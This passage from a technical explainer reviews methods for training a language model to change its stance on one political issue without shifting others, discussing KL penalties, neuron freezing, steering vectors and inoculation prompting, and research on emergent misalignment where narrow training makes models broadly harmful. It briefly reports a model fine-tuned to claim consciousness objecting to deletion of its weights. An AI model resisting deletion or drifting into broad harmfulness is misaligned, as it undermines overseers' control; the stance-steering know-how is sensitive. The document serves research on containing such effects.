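Kaczér and colleagues calculated their KL penalty on the harmful training examples themselves, with λ at 0.1. The political equivalent would be a penalty on target questions alone. They also tested LDIFS, a method that Mukhoti and colleagues published in 2024, which penalises changes in the model's internal activity:

L = cross-entropy + λ · ‖x − x₀‖²

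To get x, the program takes the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) at every fifth layer and every fragment of the text, and joins them into one long vector. It gets x₀ from the original model the same way. The penalty is the squared distance between the two vectors.

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over training on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice.

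| Training | Harmful answers, unrelated questions | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions | Harmful answers, training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| With KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| With LDIFS penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |

The KL penalty removed about 92 percent of the spread to unrelated questions and nearly all the incoherence. It also removed almost half of the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. The proportional loss was smallest for medical advice, where the rate in the training subject fell from 52 to 36 percent, and largest for legal advice, where it fell from 23 to 9 percent. Mixing in selected ordinary answers preserved the narrow behaviour much better. The LDIFS penalty had almost no effect.

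The spread fell much further than the narrow behaviour did, so the penalty seems to have done more than slow the training. The scoring exaggerates the difference, though. The judge rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and only answers below 30 counted as harmful. If the penalty raised a typical bad answer from 20 to 40, the harmful rate would drop to zero while most of the damage remained. Political spillover can matter without crossing a threshold, and a test that averages lean scores would record the remaining shift, so the same penalty should produce a less dramatic result on such a test.

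LDIFS may have failed because its distance counts every direction of change equally. Kaczér and colleagues cite several studies that traced emergent misalignment to particular directions in a model's activations. A small movement along one such direction can change the character of the model's answers while adding little to a distance summed over thousands of dimensions. Kaczér and colleagues also found their methods very sensitive to the settings, so a different λ or different layers might work better.

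The team then checked whether the penalties block harmless learning. In one task, OpSwap, the model had to simplify algebraic expressions. The symbols had their usual meanings at the easiest level, but at the three harder levels the meanings were swapped, so a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning brought Qwen to between 30 and 38 percent correct on the harder levels. With the KL penalty, it scored 0, 1 and 0 percent, the same as before training. On the easiest level, it scored 48 percent with the penalty and 37 percent without it. With LDIFS, its scores on all four levels were close to those from ordinary fine-tuning.

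The penalty didn't hinder every new skill. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored zero. Fine-tuning raised the score to 42 percent without the KL penalty and 45 percent with it. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics with a smaller Qwen model, accuracy rose from 66 percent to 91 percent without the penalty and 88 percent with it.

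These results may mean that a KL penalty does the most harm when training contradicts something the original model does with confidence. Training a model to read a plus sign as multiplication does this, while training it to answer in Faroese mostly doesn't. Stance training might or might not, depending on how consistently the original model takes one side. Raising support from 50 to 80 percent gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, but raising it from 2 to 80 percent gives 2.63 nats.

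How firmly a model holds its stance varies by topic. *PReSS* (2025) tested 12 models on 19 political topics by putting arguments to them and observing which stances held. A model that leaned left overall could still hold a stable right-leaning stance on particular topics. When the researchers prompted or fine-tuned models towards the opposite ideology, the unstable stances changed more readily than the stable ones, which resisted. This result can inform the choice of penalty questions as well as the choice of λ. Off-target issues on which the original model gives way easily are the most likely to drift, so they should get more of the questions.

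The value of λ doesn't carry over from one program to another. In the two-answer example, a λ of 0.1 on the target question would let support rise above 99.9 percent, but in Qwen the same value cut the narrow behaviour nearly in half. Real answers contain many fragments, and a program that adds up the divergence over them penalises a long answer far more than a program that takes the average. It is safer to try several values and choose between them by the measured shifts on target and off-target questions.

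### Why a narrow change is hard to keep

The KL penalty can suppress the spread of harmful behaviour, but the effect may not last. Kaczér and colleagues summarise *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) as finding that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful in one subject only, and that the general solution is more stable. A KL penalty kept the harm from spreading, but it spread after a small amount of training without the penalty.

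They measured the size of the change by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The toy model of counter-stance data illustrates why a confined change can have a larger norm. There, a shared shift s moves every issue and a separate shift d − s moves only the target. With values that roughly match the spillover in GPT-4.1, the cost is

0.25·s² + (d − s)²

The combination with the lowest penalty has s at 0.8d and a penalty of 0.2d². A fully confined change has s at zero and a penalty of d², five times as large. If the penalty represents the squared size of the weight change, the confined change is about 2.2 times as large as the one with the lowest penalty.

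Under the same model, a developer who removes the penalty too early could lose much of the confinement in a short extra training run. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the target further because the wanted answers are never completely certain. Raising their probability from 80 to 95 percent, for example, still lowers the loss by 0.17. Without the penalty, each further step takes the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the other issues move eight points for every ten the target moves.

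A developer should therefore keep the penalty on until the last training step and measure the off-target answers again after any later fine-tuning. Someone else, such as a customer adapting an open-weight model, may do that fine-tuning without knowing that the model's position on the minimum wage depended on a penalty.

Some of the evidence about stability is weaker than the rest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. The team later traced most of this effect to differences in answer length. When they equalised the lengths and kept the meaning, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. They conclude that superficial features of the training data can strongly affect judgements about how permanent or reversible misalignment is.

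That doesn't refute Soligo and colleagues, whose claim is about both the size and the stability of the weight change. But it means a political version of the experiment should control for length. If the stance answers are 300 words long and the off-target examples are 50, the model may learn to take sides when it writes long answers. Tests with short answers would then make the change look confined to the target issue.

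### Finding neurons that several topics share

Whereas a penalty restrains the whole model, Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the parts that carry a political leaning from one topic to another, so that training could leave them unchanged. They looked at the feed-forward layers, which contain thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron produces a single number, its activation, for each fragment of text.

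For each of the six topics in IDEOINST, the team trained one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers. They ran both copies over the same text and calculated a score for every neuron i and topic t:

Sᵢ(t) = √[ (1/T) Σⱼ (aᵢ,right(j) − aᵢ,left(j))² ]

Here aᵢ,right(j) and aᵢ,left(j) are the neuron's activations at fragment j in the right-trained and left-trained copies, and T is the number of fragments in the answers. If a neuron has activations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 in the right-trained copy and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the left-trained one, the squared differences are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16, their mean is 0.28, and the score is about 0.53. A neuron that has the same activations in both copies scores zero.

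For each topic, the neurons whose score exceeds a threshold γ form a set N. The sets define two kinds of neuron:

- general political neurons: G = N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ … ∩ N₆
- topic-specific neurons for topic t: Nₜ \ G

A general political neuron is on the lists for all six topics, and a topic-specific neuron is on the list for topic t but not on all six. The term "topic-specific" is misleading, because a neuron on the lists for crime, race, the economy, immigration and gender, but not science, counts as topic-specific for each of those five, and training it could affect them all.

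With γ at 5 percent, general neurons made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent. If each topic's list held the top 5 percent of neurons, then 87 percent of every list was common to all six topics. This overlap is consistent with a shared political mechanism. But the score doesn't adjust for how much a neuron normally varies, so the overlap could also come from neurons that have large activations or change a lot after any fine-tuning. Comparing copies of the model trained on formal and informal answers about cooking would show how many of the same neurons appear without any politics.

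Zhang and colleagues checked the neurons' influence with activation patching. They gave a question to a copy of the model trained to lean right and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. They then gave the original model the same question and replaced only those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. All four original models leaned left on nearly every topic, so a move to the right would be easy to detect.

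Patching the general neurons moved the answers to the right on all six topics, as well as on statements from the Political Compass and another online quiz, the IDRlabs Ideologies Test. Patching the topic-specific neurons moved answers on the matching topic substantially and on the others slightly. The team attributes the slight shifts to overlap between the topics, though the loose definition of "topic-specific" could also explain them.

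The patching test is better evidence than the score alone because it shows that these neurons can change the stance. It doesn't show that they handle only politics, or that the stance depends on them alone. Zhang and colleagues first found most of the neurons in the topmost layers, but the published version of July 2026 places them in the middle and later layers. The search for stable internal markers of emergent misalignment has also had mixed results, and *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence for them.

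*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives some independent reason to expect a shared political structure in a model before stance training begins. It argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, gives only shallow alignment and leaves the underlying partisan structure intact. If so, stance training may draw on existing associations, which would also explain why so few examples can move so many opinions.

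### Freezing the shared neurons

InhibitFT, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on these results, freezes the general neurons and trains the rest of the model as usual. During each training step, the program calculates how every weight should change, then sets that change to zero for the output weights and biases of the frozen neurons. The team tested the method only with right-leaning training. For comparison, they also froze neurons chosen at random.

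The table shows the root-mean-square shift on the five off-target topics for Llama-3.1-8B, on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 49% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 29% |
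| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 8% |

Freezing the general neurons reduced spillover for every training topic, by nearly half for crime but hardly at all for science. Freezing random neurons didn't reduce it, so the benefit depends on the choice of neurons. For race in one model, freezing random neurons raised spillover by 0.2 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which is as large as the method's average benefit and may reflect noise between training runs. In the other 23 combinations of model and topic, random freezing changed spillover by less than 0.08. Freezing the general neurons lowered spillover in all 24 combinations, and by more than 0.08 in 20 of them, so chance is unlikely to explain the reduction.

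Neurons with high scores may also be unusually active, and freezing very active neurons might reduce all learning more than freezing less active ones. A stricter control would test this by freezing random neurons that are typically as active as the general ones.

#### The claimed reduction of 20 percent

Zhang and colleagues claim a reduction of about 20 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but that figure is a fall in points on the stance scale. The next table extends the comparison to their other three models, with averages over the six training topics. The last column is the average of the six percentage reductions.

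| Model | Average shift, ordinary | Average shift, frozen | Fall in points on the scale | Claimed reduction | Reduction relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.207 | 20.6% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.379 | 0.227 | 0.152 | 20.3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.517 | 0.318 | 0.199 | 19.9% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.559 | 0.361 | 0.198 | 19.8% | 35% |

The percentages claimed for the two Qwen models are also absolute drops multiplied by 100. For Llama-3.2-3B, that calculation gives 15.2, so the claimed 20.3 percent matches neither the absolute drop nor the relative reduction. The published version's abstract repeats the 20 percent average.

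InhibitFT reduces spillover by about a third across the four models. If every off-target topic moved right by the average amount, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B would switch about 31 in every 100 off-target answers from left to right, and InhibitFT would switch about 21. A developer who needs to keep each shift within a few points could not rely on freezing alone.

Part of the remaining spillover may come through weights the method doesn't freeze. Freezing a neuron's weights doesn't freeze its activation, because earlier layers still change and send it different inputs. Training can also cause other neurons to take on a similar function. The frozen set also leaves out neurons shared by five topics.

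Freezing more neurons didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B, the average shift was 0.51 at 2.5 percent and 0.42 at both 5 and 7.5 percent. At 25 percent it rose to 0.58, close to the 0.63 from ordinary fine-tuning. They explain that a wide threshold separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely.

That explanation is incomplete because any neuron that passes the strict threshold on all six topics also passes the loose one. The larger frozen set therefore contains the whole smaller set, so the neurons thought to carry spillover are still frozen. The larger set may also include neurons that could have changed the target stance separately, which would force training to use other shared parts of the network. If so, a good method has to leave enough room for the narrow change as well as block the broad one.

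The team also checked whether freezing damages the model's writing, using one automatic score for grammar and another for relevance to the question. Neither changed much. But the grammar scores mostly lie between 0.03 and 0.07 regardless of the model version, so this measure may not detect damage.

#### Using the method on a new issue

A developer who followed the published procedure would have to train twelve models, a left and a right copy for each of six topics, before training the one they want. They could then reuse the neuron lists for several later stances on the same original model.

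Zhang and colleagues found the general neurons using all six topics and then measured spillover on the same topics, so their results don't show how well the method protects an issue left out of the search, such as foreign policy. A developer could test this by locating the neurons with four topics and measuring spillover on the other two.

Freezing also doesn't distinguish spillover from warranted change. The shared neurons may help a model apply a new claim about labour costs to both the minimum wage and sick pay, so freezing them may prevent a change that consistency requires. The developer can add training examples for the answers that must change, but should check that the model has learned the connection rather than just memorised the examples.

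If shared parts of the network cause spillover, protecting them should help whatever the examples look like, and the result is consistent with this. But the improvement was only about a third, so the persona explanation could still be right too. A persona could depend on attention layers, or on neurons below the threshold, as well as on the neurons that Zhang and colleagues froze.

### Smaller adapters and shorter training

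A simpler idea is to give training fewer weights to change. With LoRA, the developer chooses the adapter's rank r. The program leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 4,000 rows and 19,000 columns, it contains 76 million numbers. At rank 1, B is a single column of 4,000 numbers and A is a single row of 19,000, so training changes only 23,000 numbers. Even an adapter this small may learn more than a narrow lesson.

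The evidence from emergent misalignment contradicts this. Kaczér and colleagues used rank 32, but they cite work by Turner, Soligo and others in which rank-1 adapters in only a few layers produced emergent misalignment, in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. The post *function vectors as a model diffing tool* describes such models, made by training a rank-1 adapter on a feed-forward layer's output matrix. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports misalignment from narrow training with either a single adapter or adapters throughout the model.

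Low rank limits how many directions a change can take, but not how many questions it affects. For an input x, a rank-1 adapter adds B·(A·x) to the layer's output. Because A·x is a single number, the adapter always pushes the output along the same direction B, and only the strength of the push varies. If B happens to be a direction such as "write like a conservative", a tiny adapter is enough to shift every opinion. To confine the change to one issue, A·x would have to be close to zero for every off-target question, and nothing in the ordinary loss rewards that.

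Small adapters could even make it harder to confine the change to one issue. If changing the model's answer on the minimum wage takes one direction and cancelling the effect on gun laws takes another, a rank-1 adapter can't provide both. This prediction is untested for political stances. A developer could test it by training adapters at ranks 1, 8 and 32 until each has moved the target stance by the same amount, then comparing the shifts on other issues.

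Shorter training probably helps only modestly. In the toy model, the ratio of spillover to target change stays at 80 percent throughout training, so stopping early reduces both in proportion. It does avoid the extra spillover from training after the target stance is strong enough. The developer can test copies of the model saved during training on held-out target questions and keep the earliest one that reaches the intended stance. The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because it can keep falling long after that point as the model becomes more certain of the same answers.

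## Using prompts and activation vectors instead of, or during, training

Some developers can change a model's stance on one issue without training it. They can state the new position in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, or add a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's activations while it writes. Neither method changes the weights, so removing the prompt or vector restores the original model. Researchers have also used prompts and vectors during training to reduce what a model learns beyond the intended lesson.

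### Five examples in place of fine-tuning

Graham and colleagues compared their fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 with the original model, which they gave a system prompt containing five of the economics examples used for fine-tuning. Each answer in the prompt was about 150 words, and the team averaged the results over five random draws of examples. The prompt included an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values "across all topics — not just economics". In the table, negative numbers are shifts to the right. The fine-tuning figures differ slightly from those quoted earlier, apparently because they come from separate runs.

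| Category | Right, fine-tuned | Right, prompted | Left, fine-tuned | Left, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out economics (target) | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Politics outside the West | −0.26 | +0.03 | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Science and technology | −0.17 | −0.02 | +0.23 | +0.15 |
| Average of all ten off-target categories | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

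The right-leaning examples produced a target shift about 80 percent as large as fine-tuning did, with almost none of the spillover. Little of this low spillover comes from opposite shifts canceling out across categories, because the root mean square of the ten off-target shifts was also small, at 0.04 compared with 0.22 for fine-tuning. The left-leaning examples produced about 70 percent of fine-tuning's target shift and about 70 percent of its spillover, so they moved the other categories about as much per point of change on economics as fine-tuning did.

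GPT-4.1's own political leaning may explain the difference. Prompting it with the classical-music snob's answers moved its answers on criminal justice 0.19 to the left, although fine-tuning on the same data moved them slightly right. Examples of any kind may make the model more likely to state opinions, and its default opinions lean left. If so, the off-target results combine a leftward shift of about 0.07 from prompting in general with a partisan shift of about 0.08 in the direction the examples lean. The partisan shift on economics was about 0.19, so roughly 40 percent of it carried over to other subjects, compared with more than 80 percent for fine-tuning. A prompt with five balanced examples would test this explanation.

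The experiment's prompt was meant to spread the outlook, so the results don't measure how well a prompt can confine a stance to one issue. Graham and colleagues report that removing the instruction about all topics weakens the shift, so a prompt restricted to one issue would probably spill over less. But they didn't test such a prompt, and their target was all of economics rather than a single policy.

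They also suggest using a few-shot prompt, which takes little compute, to preview what fine-tuning will do. But the preview can make fine-tuning look safer than it is. On criminal justice, the right-leaning prompt moved the model slightly left, while fine-tuning moved it far to the right.

### Writing a prompt for one issue

A single-issue prompt should not describe a type of person, and neither should the instructions for writing training answers. When Graham and colleagues used their description of a market-minded economist as a system prompt, it strongly changed the model's tone but shifted its ideology less, and less coherently, than the five examples did.

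Role descriptions can also shift a model's attitudes more than intended. In a separate check, the team used data from other researchers who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious. The fine-tuned model expressed 20 related attitudes, such as objecting to the deletion of its weights, in 31.5 percent of cases on average. Putting ten training examples in a prompt gave 27.4 percent, while an instruction to pretend to be conscious gave 82.3 percent. An instruction to answer as a conservative could plausibly bring in unwanted opinions in the same way, though this result isn't about politics.

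For the minimum wage, the prompt could state that the model opposes any increase because more expensive labour means fewer jobs. It could then list the other answers that must change, such as the one on farm workers, and tell the model to answer everything else as usual. The model can follow that last instruction only approximately, because it can't look up what it would have written without the prompt.

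A more reliable approach is to add the stance text only to questions that are about the target issue or whose answers must change. A small classifier can flag these questions first. For every question it doesn't flag, the model receives exactly the same input as before, so there is no spillover. The remaining risks are classifier errors and requests that mix subjects, such as drafting a party manifesto.

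Limiting the change to one issue is harder in long conversations because the model's earlier answers remain in its input. If it has just argued against the minimum wage, that argument is still there when the user asks about guns. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a related effect from tests in which simulated users stated a view on abortion before the assistant was asked about gun control. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), xAI's Grok averaged 3.08 for strongly anti-abortion users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. Grok was the only assistant whose gun answers varied with the user's abortion views. The cue was the user's identity and not a system prompt, so the result shows only that an opinion on one issue can affect answers on another within a conversation. A developer should also test off-target questions after a discussion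 of the target issue.

A prompt won't be enough if the developer plans to release the weights, because users can leave it out. It may also fail on issues where the original model has a strong stance.

### Building a steering vector for one issue

A steering vector for one issue should change the model's stance on that issue without adding a general push to the left or right. One way to build it is as follows:

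1. Write questions about the target issue, each with an answer that takes the new side and one that takes the opposite side. Match the answers for length and tone, or the vector will include differences in style.
2. Run every answer through the model and record the activations at one layer, averaged over the answer.
3. Subtract the average for the opposite side from the average for the new side. The result is the issue direction, v.
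4. Do the same for several issues on the "must not move" list, always subtracting in the same political direction. Average the results and scale them to length 1 to get the shared direction, u.
5. Remove the shared part from the issue direction: w = v − (v·u)u.
6. While the model writes, add the remainder at the chosen layer: h′ = h + α·w/‖w‖.

Here v·u is the dot product, which measures how far v extends along u. h and h′ are the activations before and after steering, ‖w‖ is the length of w, and α sets the steering strength.

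*Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) found the strongest ideological signals in the middle layers of small open models, which gives some guidance on choosing a layer. Early layers mostly captured wording, and very late ones affected fluency. The paper's vectors came from a classifier trained to separate left-leaning from right-leaning activations, and each covered a whole ideological axis instead of one issue.

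#### What removing the shared part costs

Two dimensions are enough to show the problem, though real activations have thousands. Let the shared direction be u = (1, 0), issue A's vector be (3, 4), and issue B's vector be (4.8, 1.4). Both issue vectors have length 5, but B's lies almost entirely along the shared direction.

| | Issue A | Issue B |
|---|---|---|
| Issue direction | (3, 4) | (4.8, 1.4) |
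| After removing the shared part | (0, 4) | (0, 1.4) |
| Length that remains | 80% | 28% |
| Strength needed for the original effect on the target | 6.25 | 17.9 |
| Agreement between example pairs, before removal | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Agreement between example pairs, after removal | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The strengths are based on the assumption that the model's stance on an issue depends on how far its activations move along that issue's own direction. Adding the full vector moves them 5 units. After the removal, each unit of strength moves them 0.8 units for A and 0.28 for B, so moving them the same 5 units for B takes a vector more than three times as strong as the original.

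The last two rows give the cosine similarity between different pairs of answers, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They assume that each pair also contains a random part of length 2, outside the two dimensions shown. Before the removal, the similarity is 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86, for both issues. Afterwards it is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.80, for A and 1.96/(1.96 + 4), or 0.33, for B, so most of the similarity on B came from the general political leaning.

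That matters because Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the pairs agree in direction. All seven types of prompt they used to build vectors had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often reversed in individual ones. The remainder for an issue like B would probably be a poor steering vector.

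Stronger steering also magnifies errors in the estimate of the shared direction. If the estimate is off by five degrees, the vector for B at strength 17.9 still pushes the model about 1.6 units along the true shared direction, compared with only 0.5 units for A.

The number of real issues that resemble B is unknown, but it may be large, because Zhang and colleagues' lists of political neurons were largely the same for all six topics. Removing an average also doesn't protect every issue equally. Gun laws, for example, may share something with the minimum wage that the average misses. A developer can remove each protected issue's direction separately, but this shortens the remainder further. The developer should leave out issues on which a change is warranted, such as sick pay, because this step may otherwise remove the claim about labour costs that connects them to the target.

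### Tests of steering on political directions

Most published political vectors represent a broad ideology. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Tianyi Zhang (2025) used DW-NOMINATE scores, which place members of the US Congress on a left–right scale according to their votes. Zhang trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a politician's score from the activity of a model's attention heads (the parts of a layer that pass information between words). Zhang then shifted the activations along the directions the probes had found and tested the model on detecting political bias, simulating votes, and rewriting biased text neutrally.

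The directions carried over well to detecting bias but less well to simulating votes. Zhang concludes that the model represents ideology in several partly separate structures. That is encouraging for changing one stance without moving the others, since fully entangled opinions couldn't be steered separately. But removing a single shared direction may leave other shared parts in place. Steering also affected liberal and conservative outputs differently, so a developer can't assume that a vector tested in one direction will work equally well in reverse.

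*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) covered seven models and 14 languages. Its interventions on attention heads moved models towards a chosen ideology in several languages, and the shifts persisted when the researchers reworded the questions. This is good evidence that steering can change a model's overall leaning, but a developer targeting one issue is trying to avoid that kind of change.

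*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) tests a vector for opposition to immigration, which is closer to a single-issue stance. The vector's effect was smaller and less stable when the researchers steered other behaviours at the same time, including agreeableness and wealth seeking, than when they used it alone. Merging several vectors into one sometimes reduced the model's output to repetitive patterns. A developer who wants new stances on three issues therefore can't add three vectors and expect each to work as it did alone.

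Some evidence on side effects comes from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which tested three steering vectors at eleven strengths. On one general benchmark, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points as the strength increased. Light steering with two of the vectors slightly improved scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Benchmarks like these can detect a loss of ability, but they don't show whether the model's opinions on other issues have changed.

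Fluency is a greater concern at the steering strengths an issue like B would need. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which strong steering degraded the text and some behaviours couldn't be steered at all. Vectors also worked less well when the prompts differed from those used to build them, so a vector built from policy questions may fail when a user asks for a speech or a short story.

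In one experiment, Tam steered a model along features for political content, such as progressive advocacy, and separately along features for style, such as formal or institutional language. He tested it on political, scientific and non-political prompts. A developer could use the same comparison as a control for a single-issue vector. If a style vector of equal strength moves answers on other subjects just as far, the movement probably has little to do with politics.

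### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Preventive steering and inoculation prompting both supply an unwanted trait while the model trains and stop supplying it afterwards. This reduces how much of the trait the weights have to learn.

Suppose a model gives right-leaning answers 10 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the training answers lean right. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), training has to raise the model by 5.1, from −2.2 to 2.9. If a prompt or vector used during training raises the log-odds by 4.4, the model starts at 90 percent and the weights need to add only about 0.7. When the developer removes the prompt or vector afterward, the log-odds fall to about −1.5, which means only 19 percent of answers lean right. The training steps also start out smaller, because each right-leaning example pushes the log-odds up in proportion to 1 − p, which is initially 0.1 instead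 of 0.9.

Supplying too much of the trait can reverse the effect. With a rise of 6, the model starts out giving right-leaning answers 98 percent of the time, and training pushes that down towards 95. Once the added trait is removed, the model gives right-leaning answers about 4.5 percent of the time, less often than the original model did.

Runjin Chen and other researchers proposed preventive steering in 2025. Kaczér and colleagues tested it against emergent misalignment. They had a model answer questions under a system prompt calling for an evil assistant and again under one calling for a helpful assistant. They kept only the answers that a judge confirmed matched their prompts, then subtracted the average activations of the helpful answers from those of the evil ones. The result, called a persona vector, points from helpful towards evil. They added this vector to the model's activations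 throughout training, with the steering coefficient α set to 5.

Inoculation prompting uses a prompt to request the trait during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

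A prompt used during training has to describe the trait it is meant to keep the model from learning. In training on insecure code, prompts about malice or coding errors prevented most of the broader harmful behavior, but a similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not. The prompt can also describe the trait indirectly, through an association. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction at keeping the model from learning to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

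One of their data sets resembles the music examples that shifted GPT-4.1's politics. It contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it produced some broadly harmful answers. Training with a system prompt that described a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced these answers, and the model still learned the unusual tastes.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Of their experiments, the one on restaurant reviews is the closest to a political association. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and other reviews always had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that had learned to rely on ambiance would do badly. Training with instructions to score ambiance reviews higher recovered,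 at best, most of the lost accuracy, while training with instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

Wichers and colleagues also found that the more strongly a prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the more of that behaviour it usually prevents the model from learning. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the original model didn't follow the instructions at all, so this method of choosing prompts failed. Small changes in wording also mattered. In training on sycophantic mathematics answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

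### Results against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to questions on the training subject (the narrow lesson) and to unrelated questions (the spread). Each figure comes from a single training run.

| Training subject | Within subject: ordinary | Steering | Inoculation | Unrelated: ordinary | Steering | Inoculation |
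|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 51.6 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Legal advice | 22.7 | 3.9 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 |
| Medical advice | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.5 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Security advice | 16.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 |

Preventive steering nearly eliminated the spread and reduced the share of incoherent answers to unrelated questions from 18 to 4 percent on average. But it also removed much of the narrow lesson for the three kinds of advice. The models retained the lesson only for code, perhaps because an evil persona makes bad advice much more likely but isn't enough to produce the particular coding errors in the data.

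Inoculation preserved most of the narrow behaviour in this model but reduced its spread by only about 40 percent on average. It reduced the spread more in the 32B model, but Kaczér and colleagues report that it also held back the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues, who worked mainly with GPT-4.1, found that inoculation removed nearly all the broad harm and left the narrow behaviour intact. Larger models may follow the instruction more fully, which would fit Wichers and colleagues' finding about stronger prompts.

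The KL penalty had completely blocked learning on the algebra task with swapped symbols. Models trained with preventive steering or inoculation did about as well on this task as models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, so neither method simply slows all learning.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Ordinary training had raised accuracy on the school mathematics test from 66 to 91 percent. Adding the evil vector at a strength of 1 left accuracy at 66 percent, and a strength of 5 lowered it to 38 percent. With an inoculation prompt, accuracy still reached 91 percent.

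The failure likely occurs because in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it writes itself. A strong vector can make those answers worse, which leaves fewer correct ones to reward, whereas the answers in supervised fine-tuning are fixed and the vector can't change them. A developer who trains a stance by reinforcement learning should therefore be wary of preventive steering, even at low strength.

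### Choosing a trait to supply for a political stance

For a political stance, the obvious choice is to supply a general conservative or progressive leaning, either as an instruction or as the shared direction u. None of these studies tested this, and it may not work because the leaning itself makes the target stance more likely. A prompt about Spanish avoids this problem when the target is writing in capitals, since speaking Spanish doesn't make capitals more likely and the model must still learn them through its weights. But an instruction to be conservative could already produce opposition to a higher minimum wage, along with other conservative stances, so the model might oppose the increase only while the instruction is present.

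This could be a serious problem. In the toy model used earlier for counter-stance data, a shift shared by every issue supplies 80 percent of the target's move, d. If the developer supplies a shared shift of a, training only has to add d − a, and 80 percent of that is again shared. Once the supplied shift is removed, the target has moved by d − a and the other issues by 0.8(d − a). The stance is weaker, but the other issues still move 80 percent as far as the target.

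Kaczér and colleagues' results are better than this calculation predicts. The average spread divided by the average narrow lesson is about 0.53 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.03 for preventive steering, though their strict threshold for harm exaggerates the gap. The results are probably better than predicted because the supplied trait can account for some features of a written answer but not others. For example, a malicious persona may account for the bad intent in insecure code, while the weights still have to learn the errors.

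A developer should therefore prompt for any traits of the training answers that the stance doesn't require. If the answers sound like a free-market economist, the developer could prompt for dry academic prose and a general preference for markets, without mentioning the minimum wage. If the answers are already in the model's usual voice and give only reasons specific to the target issue, there is little to prompt for except the stance itself, and inoculation will probably achieve little.

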